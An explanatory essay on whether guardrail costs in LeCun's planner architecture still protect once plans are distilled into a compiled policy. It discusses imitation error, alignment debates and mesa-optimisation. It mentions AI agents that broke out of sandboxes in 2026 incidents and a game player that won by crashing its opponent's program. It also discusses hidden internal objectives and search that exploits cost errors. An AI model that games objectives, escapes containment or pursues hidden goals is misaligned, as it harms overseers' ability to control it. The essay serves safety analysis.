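# Do safety guarantees survive when a planner is distilled into a fast policy?

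## How the design plans under safety costs and then compiles the plans

In robotics and artificial intelligence, a planner is a procedure that chooses actions while a machine is running. It predicts what each course of action would lead to and searches for the one with the lowest total cost. Engineers can build in safety by adding a cost term that grows when a predicted state is dangerous, so that the search tends to avoid plans that lead there. But each decision takes many predictions, and a robot or a car may have only a fraction of a second. Engineers therefore often distil the planner by training a neural network to output in one pass what the planner would have chosen. This network, called the compiled policy, maps the present state straight to an action without predicting, searching or computing a cost.

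Suppose the engineers chose the safety term well, so that a low cost means a safe state. Any safety the planner had came from computing that term on predicted states before acting, and the compiled policy skips this computation. How much safety remains depends on what could be guaranteed about the planner in the first place. A guarantee is a statement that a safety condition holds for every state in a stated set, or with a stated probability, under stated assumptions. Such a statement may be justified for a planner but not for a network trained to imitate it, and the network may be as hard to inspect as any other.

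The problem is sharpest in the work of Yann LeCun, former chief AI scientist at Meta. He presents planning under safety costs as the way to make advanced AI safe, but his design also compiles the plans into a fast policy. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) is a position paper that sets out the architecture but leaves many of its parts unspecified.

### The modules and the cost

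A perception module turns sensor readings x into a state s, a list of numbers that represents the relevant part of the world. The world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts all the other modules to the task.

The cost module reduces a state to a single number, which LeCun calls energy and glosses as the agent's "discomfort". It has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, and for a robot it might measure excessive external force, dangerous heat or a low battery; LeCun also suggests terms that make human pain unpleasant to the machine. The critic is a trainable part that estimates how much intrinsic cost lies ahead. It learns from memory, by comparing its estimate for a past state with the intrinsic cost that the agent recorded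 some time later. Both parts are weighted sums:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Each IC is an intrinsic term and each TC is a term of the critic. One of the ICs is a guardrail cost, a fixed term that penalises unsafe predicted states. To prevent drift towards bad behaviour, LeCun requires that neither learning nor outside modification can change the intrinsic cost. The configurator, however, changes the weights u and v from task to task so that the agent can concentrate on different subgoals. LeCun sees some danger in this and advises against any more complex adjustment of the intrinsic cost, because it could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". The configurator, a module inside the agent that LeCun calls the most mysterious part of the proposal, still sets how much a guardrail counts, although the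 designer fixes what it measures.

### Mode-2: planning by simulation

The architecture can act in two ways, which LeCun names after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1 (fast, habitual thought) and System 2 (slow, deliberate thought). Mode-2, the slow one, runs as follows after perception has supplied the current state s[0].

1. The actor proposes a sequence of actions a[0], …, a[T].
2. The world model simulates the sequence and predicts the states s[1], …, s[T] that would follow.
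3. The cost module scores the prediction, generally by adding up the cost of every predicted state: F = C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T]).
4. The actor changes the sequence so as to lower F, and the simulation and scoring repeat until the total stops falling.
5. The actor carries out the first action, or the first few, and the whole process begins again from the new state.

Control engineers have used this scheme, called model-predictive control (MPC), for decades. The controller plans over a short horizon, takes one action, then plans again. Replanning matters for safety because each new observation corrects small errors in the previous step's prediction. LeCun extends classical MPC by having the agent learn its world model and part of its cost from data.

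In step 4, the actor can use gradients. Every module is differentiable, so the actor can compute how a small change to each action would change the total cost, then adjust all the actions to lower it. Where the cost jumps or the actions are discrete, the actor needs another search method, such as dynamic programming or a search through a tree of possible futures.

### Mode-1 and the compile step

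In Mode-1, perception estimates the state s[0], a policy module A maps it to an action, a[0] = A(s[0]), and the action goes to the motors. LeCun notes in the diagram's caption that Mode-1 uses neither the cost nor the world model.

The cost module and the world model may still run alongside the policy module. The cost module computes the energy of the current state and stores it in memory, and the world model can make a one-step prediction and learn from its error. Neither computation affects the action, so if the policy module drives the robot into a dangerous state, the agent records the high cost only afterward. The agent also cannot easily use that record to repair the policy, because gradients do not pass through the real world. It would have to try many slightly different actions and measure the cost of each, which LeCun describes as slow and potentially dangerous.

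The policy module therefore gets its competence from the planner. The agent runs Mode-2 and obtains an optimised sequence of actions, which may be written â[0], …, â[T]. Training then adjusts the parameters of A to minimise

D(â[t], A(s[t]))

over the steps of the plan, where D is some measure of the difference between two actions. LeCun leaves D open. For a steering angle the squared difference would do: if the planner steers 10 degrees and the network 8, then D is 4. The cost C appears nowhere in the expression. A guardrail shapes the network only by having shaped the planner's choices, and the network receives those choices without the scores behind them or the alternatives that the planner rejected. In LeCun's diagram, moreover, the later states in the training sequence are the world model's predictions, so the network learns partly from situations that the agent has only simulated.

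LeCun calls a skill learned in this way "compiled". The technical name for the process is amortised inference, in which the agent does the search computation during training instead of each time it acts. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, is a well-known earlier example of training a network on search results. *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (LeCun, 2022), a lecture slide deck from two months before the paper, has a separate slide on this step headed "Compiling Mode-2 into Mode-1".

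Compiling plans into policies makes the agent faster and also lets it do several tasks at once. The agent has a single world model, which the configurator sets up for one task at a time, so planning occupies the whole system. Policy modules need less computation, and the agent can run several together for different kinds of task. Compiling is how the architecture in LeCun's paper acquires skills, and an agent built this way would presumably spend much of its operating time in Mode-1.

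### The safety claim

The 2022 paper contains little about safety. The safety claim came later, and its fullest statement is in LeCun's Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). LeCun divides the planner's cost into a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, and guardrail objectives, defined as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The guardrail costs apply to the whole predicted trajectory, so a plan that ends well is still penalized for passing through a dangerous state. When the agent plans at several levels (first which airport, then how to get a taxi), guardrails apply at each level. LeCun concludes that guardrail objectives can make such systems "safe by construction", and that the systems are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

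This design differs from that of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which developers make safer largely by further training on examples of good and bad answers. LeCun drew this contrast explicitly in a Paris talk of February 2025, part of which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. Fine-tuning covers the questions that the trainers thought of, but users can always ask others. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between LeCun and the Google executive James Manyika, makes the related point that a language model that seemed very clever can fail on a simple question because its training did not include that version of it. A planner computes its answer afresh by optimisation, even in a situation that nobody has met before, and if its cost includes a guardrail, the guardrail still applies there.

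This is a good argument for planners over fine-tuned networks, but it also applies to the compiled policy, which is itself a network trained on examples. Those examples come from a planner instead of a human expert, so they are certainly more plentiful and may be better, but the network still has to generalise from them.

The company AMI Labs has since made the claim part of its programme. It aims to build AI systems that are "controllable and safe", with world models that allow an agent to plan sequences of actions "subject to safety guardrails". LeCun spoke more generally in a public conversation in July 2025. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he compared guardrails to the engineering that makes jetliners safe, but conceded that how to design or train them is "not a solved problem".

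In autumn 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems in a series of incidents, the emphasis moved to containment. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that should have held the agents. On 12 October, at an industry meeting in Seoul, he again argued that better system architecture and safety engineering can control such risks, according to the Chinese financial news report *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (金融界, 2026). A Korean report of the same event, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), adds that he said developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, a remark that seems at odds with the Harvard slogan.

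LeCun does not appear to have explained publicly how guardrails should apply in Mode-1. The 2022 paper describes Mode-1 in detail, but its remark on guardrails concerns the weights of the planner's cost. The Harvard slides describe guardrails in detail but don't cover Mode-1. The architecture might allow a repair, such as having a high recorded cost stop the policy module or return control to the planner. LeCun gives no such rule, and a rule triggered by a high cost in the current state would act only once the agent was already in trouble.

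### What the planner guarantees

In the equations, the planner returns the action sequence with the lowest predicted total cost among those the search examined. Each guardrail is a term in that total, so it acts as a soft penalty that a large enough reduction in the other costs can outweigh. "Safe by construction" is therefore too strong if it means that a planner with guardrails cannot choose a dangerous plan.

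For example, a robot may have to cross a room with a person in it. The fast route passes close to the person. It has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail penalty of 5, which the planner multiplies by the guardrail's weight u. The slow route stays well away from the person and has a task cost of 10 and no penalty. The planner compares 2 + 5u with 10, so it takes the slow route only if u exceeds 1.6. With u = 1, the fast route's total is 7, and the robot passes close to the person even though every module is working correctly and the guardrail is on.

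A weight of 2 seems to settle the matter, with a total of 12 for the fast route against 10 for the slow one. How firmly it does so depends on everything else in the calculation:

| Situation, with u = 2 unless stated | Fast route | Slow route | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 12 | 10 | slow |
| A deadline raises the slow route's task cost to 14 | 12 | 14 | fast |
| The configurator lowers u to 1 | 7 | 10 | fast |
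| The world model misjudges the distance and predicts half the penalty | 7 | 10 | fast |
| The penalty arises in one predicted future out of five, and the planner averages over them | 4 | 10 | fast |
| The same five futures, but the planner counts only the worst | 12 | 10 | slow |
| The search never comes upon the slow route | 12 | not examined | fast |

The failures caused by the deadline and the lowered weight occur only with soft penalties. A hard constraint would avoid them because the planner would minimise the task cost only among plans whose predicted states are all safe. It would exclude the fast route whether the slow route's task cost was 10 or 1,000. But sometimes no plan satisfies the constraint, and the planner needs a fallback, such as stopping. A soft penalty always yields some plan, which is one reason engineers like it.

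If choosing safety never adds more than B to the task cost and every unsafe plan incurs a penalty of at least g, then any penalty weight above B/g makes the planner choose as it would under a hard constraint. In the example, B is 8 and g is 5, which gives 1.6 again. But planning by gradients works best with smooth costs, and a smooth penalty rises from zero at the edge of the danger zone, so it has no positive minimum g. Suppose that entering the zone to a depth d saves bd in task cost and incurs a penalty of ud². The total is lowest at d = b/(2u). Doubling the weight halves the intrusion, but no finite weight removes it. Designers can draw the zone wider than necessary so that small intrusions do no harm, but safety then depends on the margin as much as on the penalty.

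AMI Labs writes of planning "subject to" guardrails. In optimisation, that phrase introduces a hard constraint, but AMI Labs may be using it in its ordinary sense. In LeCun's published equations, the guardrails are terms in a sum, and the Harvard slides likewise describe the planner as minimising its objectives.

The other failures in the table would also defeat a hard constraint, because the constraint applies to predicted states and the predictions can be wrong. According to LeCun, prediction can fail because the world is random or chaotic, the sensors miss something, or the world model has too little capacity or was trained on too little data. When the world is unpredictable, the planner can sample several futures and minimise the average cost, or a mixture of average and variance. LeCun's 2024 slides also include planning for the worst case. The table shows that this choice alone can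 decide whether the robot passes the person, and even the worst case is only the worst among the futures that the model generated. With k possible values for each unknown, there are kᵗ trajectories after t steps, so the planner has to prune them. The same slides list planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans in uncertain regions as unsolved problems.

The search can also fail. LeCun warns that the optimisation may be very difficult, especially when the cost changes abruptly with the action. In his conversation with Manyika, he recalls that the pioneers of AI set out to solve every problem by search and found most of the interesting ones intractable. Such a planner will usually return a good plan without proof that it is the best. Steps beyond the horizon T enter the total cost only through the critic, so the planner judges later dangers by a trained estimate of the guardrail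 cost rather than by the guardrail itself.

The planned trajectory is therefore guaranteed to be safe if a safe plan exists, the world model predicts correctly along the plans that matter, the weights are high enough, the search comes close enough to the minimum, and the danger falls within the horizon or the critic anticipates it. These conditions are demanding, but an engineer can check or improve some of them before the robot moves by testing the world model against recorded data, reading off the weights, giving the search more time, and looking at the predicted trajectory and its guardrail cost. A compiled policy gives the engineer none of these quantities to inspect. At best it inherits the planner's errors, and it adds an imitation error, the difference between its action and the planner's in the same state.

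### Replacing the planner, starting it off, or proposing plans to it

How much all this affects safety depends greatly on what the agent does with the network's output. LeCun names two uses. The compiled policy can replace the planner and produce actions directly in Mode-1, or it can draft a plan that Mode-2 then improves. The network could also propose several complete plans for the world model and the cost to score, and the agent would carry out the best one. LeCun does not list this third use, but LeCun and Manyika discuss the same division of labour in game programs, where one network picks out promising moves and a separate component evaluates them.

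When the network only proposes plans, the guardrail still applies to every action, but the planner can choose only among those proposals. If the network has learned to propose only variations on the fast route, the planner will pick the least bad one, unless it is also set up to reject them all when their safety costs exceed a threshold and do something known to be safe instead.

When the network supplies the planner's first draft, the planner still uses the cost and can change the draft. How much it changes depends on the search method. A gradient method makes small changes that must each lower the total cost, so it tends to stop at the nearest low point. In the room with the person, with u = 2, a draft that takes the fast route may end as a slightly improved fast route with a cost of nearly 12, although the slow route has a cost of 10, because every path between the two runs through the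 furniture. The network's draft has then in effect determined the route. Starting from several different drafts makes this less likely, but it takes some of the time that the network was meant to save.

If the compiled policy replaces the planner, the robot executes each action without first computing the guardrail cost of its likely outcome. With u = 2, the planner would have taken the slow route, and a well-trained network will usually take it too. If the network fails to take it in some state, nothing in Mode-1 will stop the robot.

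## Arguments from the design: what a policy without the cost function loses

The case for calling LeCun's planner safe by design rests on four properties that are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. Engineers can read the planner's objective. If they change it, the behaviour changes at once. The planner evaluates each situation afresh, including situations that never came up in training. Each action has a predicted outcome that explains why the planner chose it. A compiled policy by itself keeps none of these properties in full, but some losses are larger than others, and engineers can compensate for some of them.

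### What compiling does to each property

In the example of the robot crossing a room, an engineer can look up the planner's guardrail weight and see that u is 2. The compiled policy contains no such number, so the engineer has to infer it from the policy's behaviour. If the policy takes the slow route, its behaviour fits any u above 1.6, so the engineer can't tell a weight of 2 from a weight of 200. Trials in other rooms would narrow the range, but only if the policy behaves in all of them as though it minimised one fixed cost. The engineer still has the planner's cost function, but it may not describe the policy trained on the planner's examples.

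Suppose the engineers first set u to 1, so the robot takes the fast route past the person. After a complaint they raise u to 2, and the planner switches to the slow route at its next calculation. A policy compiled at u = 1 keeps taking the fast route, because u appears nowhere in it. The engineers have to rerun the planner with the new weight, discard the old examples, which now show the wrong route, and retrain the policy. They have to do the same when they correct a mistake in the world model.

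Designers can recover part of this loss by making the weight u an input, so that the network computes A(s, u) instead of A(s), and by training it on plans made under several weights. If those weights are only 1 and 3, the network sees the fast route at 1 and the slow route at 3. These examples are consistent with a switch anywhere in between, while the planner switches at 1.6. More closely spaced weights would fix that, but they would not help with a guardrail added after training. A policy compiled at u = 2, without u as an input, does have an advantage if the configurator wrongly lowers u to 1, because it keeps to the slow route while the planner immediately switches to the fast one.

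Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues observe in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that in unfamiliar situations a planner can work out the best action for the case at hand, whereas training has to find rules of thumb that hold across cases. The planner can still fail, because its world model is also a trained network and may predict badly in a strange room. But the world model's task is probably easier than the policy's, because a robot's wheels respond to its motors in much the same way everywhere, while the right route differs from room to room. If a guest has left a suitcase on the slow route, the world model only has to predict that the robot would hit it, but the compiled policy must already have learned what to do about suitcases or obstacles in general.

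The planner also leaves a record of its reasons. When it takes the slow route, the log contains two predicted trajectories with totals of 12 and 10, and the difference between them caused the choice. Engineers can make a similar record for the compiled policy by using the world model to predict the outcome of its action. That prediction may be accurate, and useful for stopping a bad action, but it did not cause the action. Running the planner on the same state afterwards doesn't show what caused the action either. Even when the planner and the policy agree, the policy may have responded to something irrelevant, such as the colour of the carpet, in which case it will fail when someone changes the carpet.

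### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization*, put this contrast in general terms. A direct optimiser searches for a solution each time it meets a problem. An amortised optimiser learns from a stock of solved problems and then maps new problems straight to solutions. A reader's comment on Millidge's expanded version gives cleaner formulas than the post does, and they carry over to LeCun's design:

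planner: a(s) = the action a that minimises F(s, a)

policy: a(s) = A(s; φ), where φ are the parameters that minimise the average of D(â(s), A(s; φ)) over the training states

F, â and D again stand for the planner's total cost, its chosen action and the difference between two actions. Both lines contain a minimisation, but the planner minimises over actions for its current state, while training minimises over parameters, averages over past states, and finishes before the current state occurs.

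Millidge points out that with unlimited computation, a direct optimiser would find the best solution, while an amortised one would only fit the distribution of solutions in its data perfectly. If the planner was never run on a wet floor, the network cannot learn what the planner would have done there, however long it trains on the same examples.

Millidge nevertheless thinks amortised systems are likely to be much safer overall. With enough computation, a direct optimiser can behave in ways completely unlike its past behaviour, whereas an amortised one tends to stay close to its data, and its abilities are less likely to jump suddenly. This argument applies mainly to a very powerful planner with a badly chosen cost, and it is much weaker if the cost is good. One of the replies also notes that developers can spend their extra computation on generating data, and that if a search that produces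 the data finds harmful solutions, the network will learn to produce those too. This problem applies directly to LeCun's compile step, which gets its data from such a search.

### Does distillation preserve alignment?

AI safety researchers were arguing about distillation several years before LeCun's paper, because Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, had made it part of a plan for training trustworthy AI. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano used DeepMind's Go program as a model for this plan. The program chooses each move with 1,600 steps of tree search guided by a network, and training adjusts the network to predict the search's choice. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to copy.

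Christiano wanted to replace the tree search with a person who can consult many copies of an AI assistant. Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), writes the procedure as a loop:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

H is the person and A is the assistant. Amplify is the slow process where the person and copies of the assistant work on a problem together, and Distill trains a new, faster assistant to reproduce their results. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presented the scheme. The hope is that every round preserves alignment, meaning that the system still acts as the person would want. Cotra lists this as a requirement of the scheme, not an established result. In her account, Distill must produce a much faster agent that behaves as the overseer would have, "without introducing any misaligned optimization".

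That condition is harder to meet than the comparison with Go suggests. Alex Mennen's *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* (2018) notes that people measure a Go program on a single scale and so do not separate its alignment from its capability. If a Go network wins as often as the search it replaces, it has lost nothing that matters in Go. But a compiled robot policy could finish its tasks as quickly as the planner while passing a little closer to people, and the task scores would not show the difference.

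Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute attacked the condition in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be exactly as trustworthy. He worried about how fast the guarantee fades once the imitation is inexact, which he argued depends on what "near" means. If the imitator is the same person but slightly less intelligent, and the developers know that this is the only difference, the guarantee loses little. If "near" means a small numerical distance between outputs, he expected the guarantee to fail quickly against a clever adversary. If it means that a human judge cannot tell the two apart, the guarantee gives no protection against harms that humans cannot detect.

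LeCun's D measures the distance between outputs. If it is the squared difference, steering two degrees too little to avoid someone counts the same as steering two degrees too much, though only steering too little brings the robot closer to the person. Engineers could weight D so that errors towards danger count for more, which would put some of the guardrail back into training. LeCun's formula allows this weighting but does not require it.

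In replies included in Yudkowsky's text, Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible but said that his plan did not depend on it. He relied instead on two further tools. One was a more capable overseer that could use access to the imitator's internal workings to recognise actions chosen for a harmful purpose. The other was a set of methods for finding situations where the imitator would behave badly, or for proving that there are none. He called both hard problems but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic. In *Prize for probable problems*, where he invited criticism of the plan, he also listed errors that amplification magnifies among the obstacles that might make it fail. Both men therefore agreed that imitation alone does not preserve a safety guarantee, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to supply what is missing.

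LeCun's design has two advantages over Christiano's. The first is an outside standard. Yudkowsky remarked that the precise definition of winning at the end of the search keeps AlphaGo on course. A chain of imitations without such a standard could drift, because there would be no way to tell whether the latest copy was doing better or worse. LeCun's fixed intrinsic cost provides one, so repeated rounds of planning and compiling should drift less. The second advantage is that engineers can run the planner on any state they like and measure how far the network departs from it, which takes far less effort than convening a person and many assistants. Both advantages help engineers find imitation errors during development, but any error that remains can still do harm once the robot is in use.

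### Could the network acquire an objective of its own?

The discussion so far has treated the compiled policy as a network that makes mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues raise a different possibility, that training produces a network that pursues an objective. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, although the person who designed it is. By this definition LeCun's planner is an optimiser, but the compiled policy may be like the bottle cap, a product of optimisation that does no search itself.

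But training might also produce what the paper calls a mesa-optimiser, a network that carries out its own search. The network would then have an internal objective that nobody wrote down and that only needed to give good results in training. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. There, an agent that seeks red things will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

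A network trained only to copy actions has some protection against learning the wrong rule, because it receives the planner's chosen action in every training state, which is much more information than an occasional reward. But training still selects the network by its outputs. If everyone in the training rooms wore dark clothes, a network that steers around people and one that steers around dark upright shapes would produce the same outputs and get the same score.

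Whether the network would contain a search at all is less certain. Hubinger and colleagues have a simple model of when training favours one. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate solutions. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Producing a network that can search with a power of x bits costs f(x), and training spreads what remains over the N situations, so that each one receives

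(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and search uses 400 of them but is worth 20 bits in each kind of situation. With 10 kinds, a network without search has 100 bits for each and a network with search has 60 + 20 = 80, so the network does better without search. With 100 kinds, the figures are 10 and 26, so it does better with search. Search can also be more compact, since a general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than the turns of one very long maze. Engineers want planners precisely for varied environments, so the most efficient copy of a good planner may be another planner.

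Compiling is meant to save time, however, and a network with little time to compute does better with rules worked out in advance than with an internal search. Millidge likewise thinks that powerful search is hard to fit into a single pass of fixed length, although some readers replied that nobody knows what internal search requires. Hubinger and colleagues say that time pressure makes an internal search less likely, but that if one does arise, the pressure favours an objective that takes little compute to evaluate, such as avoiding dark upright shapes. They also suggest that building an explicit search into a system reduces the benefit of developing a hidden one. LeCun's Mode-2 includes an explicit search, so a policy that acts alone in Mode-1 loses this protection.

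The worry seems remote for a small network that keeps a drone level, but it is more serious for a large network that copies a general-purpose planner across many tasks. Hubinger and colleagues offered theoretical considerations, deliberately without concrete examples, and held in 2019 that the systems of the day did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. Studies of game-playing networks have since looked for planning inside them. Ordinary failure to generalise is the better-established danger, and it does not require hidden search. Hubinger's follow-up, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, covers both dangers by describing a model that performs well in training but still behaves unacceptably on some input in use.

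### The debate over LeCun's own design

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022), a forum post, argues that the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* would make AI much easier to interpret, because the agent plans explicitly with a model that only predicts. Engineers who understood the model's states could read a plan and refuse to run it if it contained a catastrophe. One reader objected that the agent would still be a "big old pile of vectors" with a cost function attached, and that engineers might not know what the cost meant in the model's own terms. A defender of the design replied more narrowly that it is easier to interpret than an agent that learns by trial and error without a world model, "provided the line between model and actor is maintained through training". The defender added that LeCun assumes the line will be maintained but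 doesn't argue for it.

If engineers trained all the modules together for success at the task, training would favour any prediction that leads to good behaviour, whether or not it is true. The world model might predict a crash on every route that tends to turn out badly, because that prediction turns the actor away. The log would still look like a list of forecasts, but some entries could in effect be instructions. Training the world model on prediction alone avoids this incentive, and another participant was moderately optimistic that it could then remain just a world model.

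Even if the line held perfectly, compiling would remove it, because a single network takes in the state and outputs the action. The defender had argued that reading a world state is much easier than working out what an agent is trying to do "from the activations of a policy network", and a policy network is what compiling produces. The same discussion includes a fallback for a dangerous agent, in which a supervising process switches the agent off if its plans look suspicious, but a compiled policy would give that process no plans to inspect.

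Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, published a longer critique in 2023, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Most of it concerns the choice of intrinsic cost. In the comments, a reader pointed out that the actor's values need not match the critic's output. Byrnes answered that the central danger is a system in which every module works as intended but the system still produces a harmful plan. He thought that more exotic failures, such as a planner hidden inside the world model, were unlikely in this kind of system and that designers could probably prevent them. The reader replied that an actor that fails to converge on the critic's objective and maximises "something else instead" was not exotic. Byrnes's ranking makes sense if the cost is the weak point. If the cost is well chosen, the failure the reader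 described matters more, and a compiled policy is an actor that can fail in this way.

### When the copy may be safer than the planner

The planner's guarantee was already conditional on its predictions, so distilling the planner should be judged by how much risk it adds. If prediction errors lead the planner dangerously close to someone once in 1,000 crossings, and imitation adds one more case in 100,000, the engineers should spend their time on the world model.

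Compiling might even reduce the risk, because search tends to find the plans whose cost the planner underestimates. Byrnes argues that if the critic wrongly assigns a low cost to some bizarre course of action, an agent that searches through bizarre courses of action is in effect looking for that mistake. Suppose that many variants of the fast route all have a true cost of 12, that the planner's estimates of them have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and that it correctly estimates the slow route's cost at 10. With 10 variants, the lowest estimate for a fast route will be about 10.5 on average, and the planner will usually take the slow route. With 1,000 variants, the lowest will be about 8.8, so the planner will almost certainly take a fast route, and the more thorough search will have made the robot more dangerous.

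A compiled policy does not search when it acts, so it cannot find new errors this way. Training may also smooth out the planner's occasional errors. If the planner takes the slow route in 95 of 100 similar rooms and a fast route that it wrongly scores as better in the other five, a network that learns the typical choice will take the slow route in all 100. But if the world model is always wrong about glass doors, the network will learn the wrong choice because it is the typical one.

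In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes makes a broader case against planners, arguing that systems that choose actions by search or by reinforcement learning (learning from reward) tend to maximise their written objective ruthlessly, in ways the programmer never intended. He treats language models as a different case because they act mostly by imitation. But they mostly imitate human behaviour, whereas a compiled policy imitates a planner. In one of his examples, an evolutionary algorithm produced a player for tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board that won by requesting moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed. A network trained to copy that player would learn to make the same moves without searching.

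### Deciding when to plan

The agent can also keep its planner for unfamiliar cases and use the compiled policy for routine ones. This is perhaps the best answer to the loss of the four properties, since the agent would give them up only where it has had plenty of practice. It requires a way to decide, in each state, whether the case is routine.

Millidge summarises cognitive science research according to which people switch between habit and planning, acting on habit when a task is familiar, when they are not concentrating or when they have too much else to do, and can plan when a task is new and they have the mental energy. AI systems, by contrast, mostly combine the two in a fixed arrangement. The human pattern is not ideal to copy, because people also stop planning under pressure. A robot would face the same difficulty in an emergency, which is often both unfamiliar and urgent, leaving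 little time to run the planner when it is most needed.

In LeCun's architecture, the configurator is the obvious candidate for deciding whether to plan, because it already sets up the other modules, but LeCun leaves it largely unspecified. If it is a trained network, its decision is also fast and unexplained.

Engineers could choose a more explicit rule for when to plan. The agent could plan whenever a state looks unlike the training states, but a familiar room with a child's foot behind the sofa may look much like them. Engineers could also train several policies and have the agent plan whenever their actions differ, though policies trained on the same examples may all make the same mistake. A fixed rule, such as always planning when a person is within two metres, is easy to read and depends only on detecting the person. The agent could also run the world model on the policy's proposed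 action and plan only if the predicted guardrail cost is too high. This applies the guardrail to each action again, but uses up some of the time that compiling saved.

Any such rule has to work in the states where the policy fails, so its average accuracy is a poor measure of its usefulness. If a policy makes ten decisions a second and one in 10,000 is dangerous, it makes a dangerous decision about every 17 minutes. A switch that catches 90 per cent of them extends the interval to nearly three hours, if the planner always gets those cases right. The robot also needs something safe to do while the planner is working. Stopping to wait usually works for a robot in a living room, but not for a car at motorway speed.

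## Mathematical results on imitation error and rarely active constraints

A low average imitation error does not guarantee safety. Engineers usually measure this error by running the planner and the compiled policy on the same held-out states and averaging the differences between their actions. The average can be low even when the error is large in a few states. The held-out states also come from the planner's runs, so they may not be the states the policy reaches when it controls the robot. And the size of the difference between two actions is a poor measure of the harm it causes.

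### A guardrail that matters in one state in 10,000

Suppose the guardrail changes the planner's choice in only 1 state in 10,000, and the compiled policy has learned everything about the planner except the guardrail. The two then agree 99.99 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 independent steps, however, the policy meets at least one state where the guardrail matters with probability

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

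At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes.

The problem is also hard to see in the average squared error. If the planner swerves by 10 degrees in those states and the network goes straight on, the mistake adds 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the average. A harmless error of a tenth of a degree in every state would add the same amount. Ordinary testing may miss the mistake too, since a random test set of 10,000 states has a 37 per cent chance of containing no guardrail state. Engineers need about 30,000 states for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

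Real steps are correlated, because a child who is behind the sofa now will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. If guardrail states come in runs of ten, the chance of meeting any in 1,000 steps falls to about 1 per cent, but each encounter lasts ten times as long.

The natural remedy is to collect extra examples near the constraint. If guardrail states make up a share p of all states and the policy errs in a share e of them, the chance of such an error within T steps is at most Tpe. When p is 1 in 10,000, lowering e from 100 per cent to 1 per cent reduces the bound for 1,000 steps from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Testing the policy on about 300 guardrail states without finding an error would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that e is below 1 per cent. Random sampling would need about three million states to find that many guardrail states.

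A planner makes it easier to find states where the guardrail matters, because engineers can run it on each state with and without the guardrail and keep the states where its choice changes. But this only finds guardrail states among those the engineers thought to generate. The calculation also takes p, the frequency of guardrail states, from the planner's runs, and a policy that drifts towards danger will meet such states more often than the planner did.

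### How one error leads to others

Standard machine learning assumes that the examples used in training come from the same source as those met in use. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this assumption fails for a policy, because its actions influence which states come next. They showed that the extra loss from imitation can grow with the square of the task's length.

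Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the states the planner visits, the policy chooses a different action from the planner with probability ε[t] at step t, and ε is the average of ε[t] over the T steps.

1. Until its first error, the policy is in exactly the states that the planner would have reached. The probability that the first error comes at step t is therefore at most ε[t].
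2. After that error the policy may be in states that it never saw in training. Nothing limits its mistakes there, so in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which is at most T in total.
3. Step t thus adds at most T × ε[t] to the expected cost. Adding up all the steps gives T × (ε[1] + … + ε[T]) = T × Tε = T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, out of a maximum possible cost of 100. If each error added a cost of 1 and had no further effect, the expected extra cost would be Tε = 0.1.

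The larger figure can be reached. Suppose the policy errs in 10 per cent of starting states and nowhere else on the planner's path, so its average error rate over 100 steps is 0.001. If the robot never recovers from an error at the start, the expected extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Errors spread evenly over the task add about half as much cost. In Kääriäinen's sequence-prediction example, each prediction takes the previous one as input, and an error rate of 0.001 on correct inputs leads to an average of about 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps.

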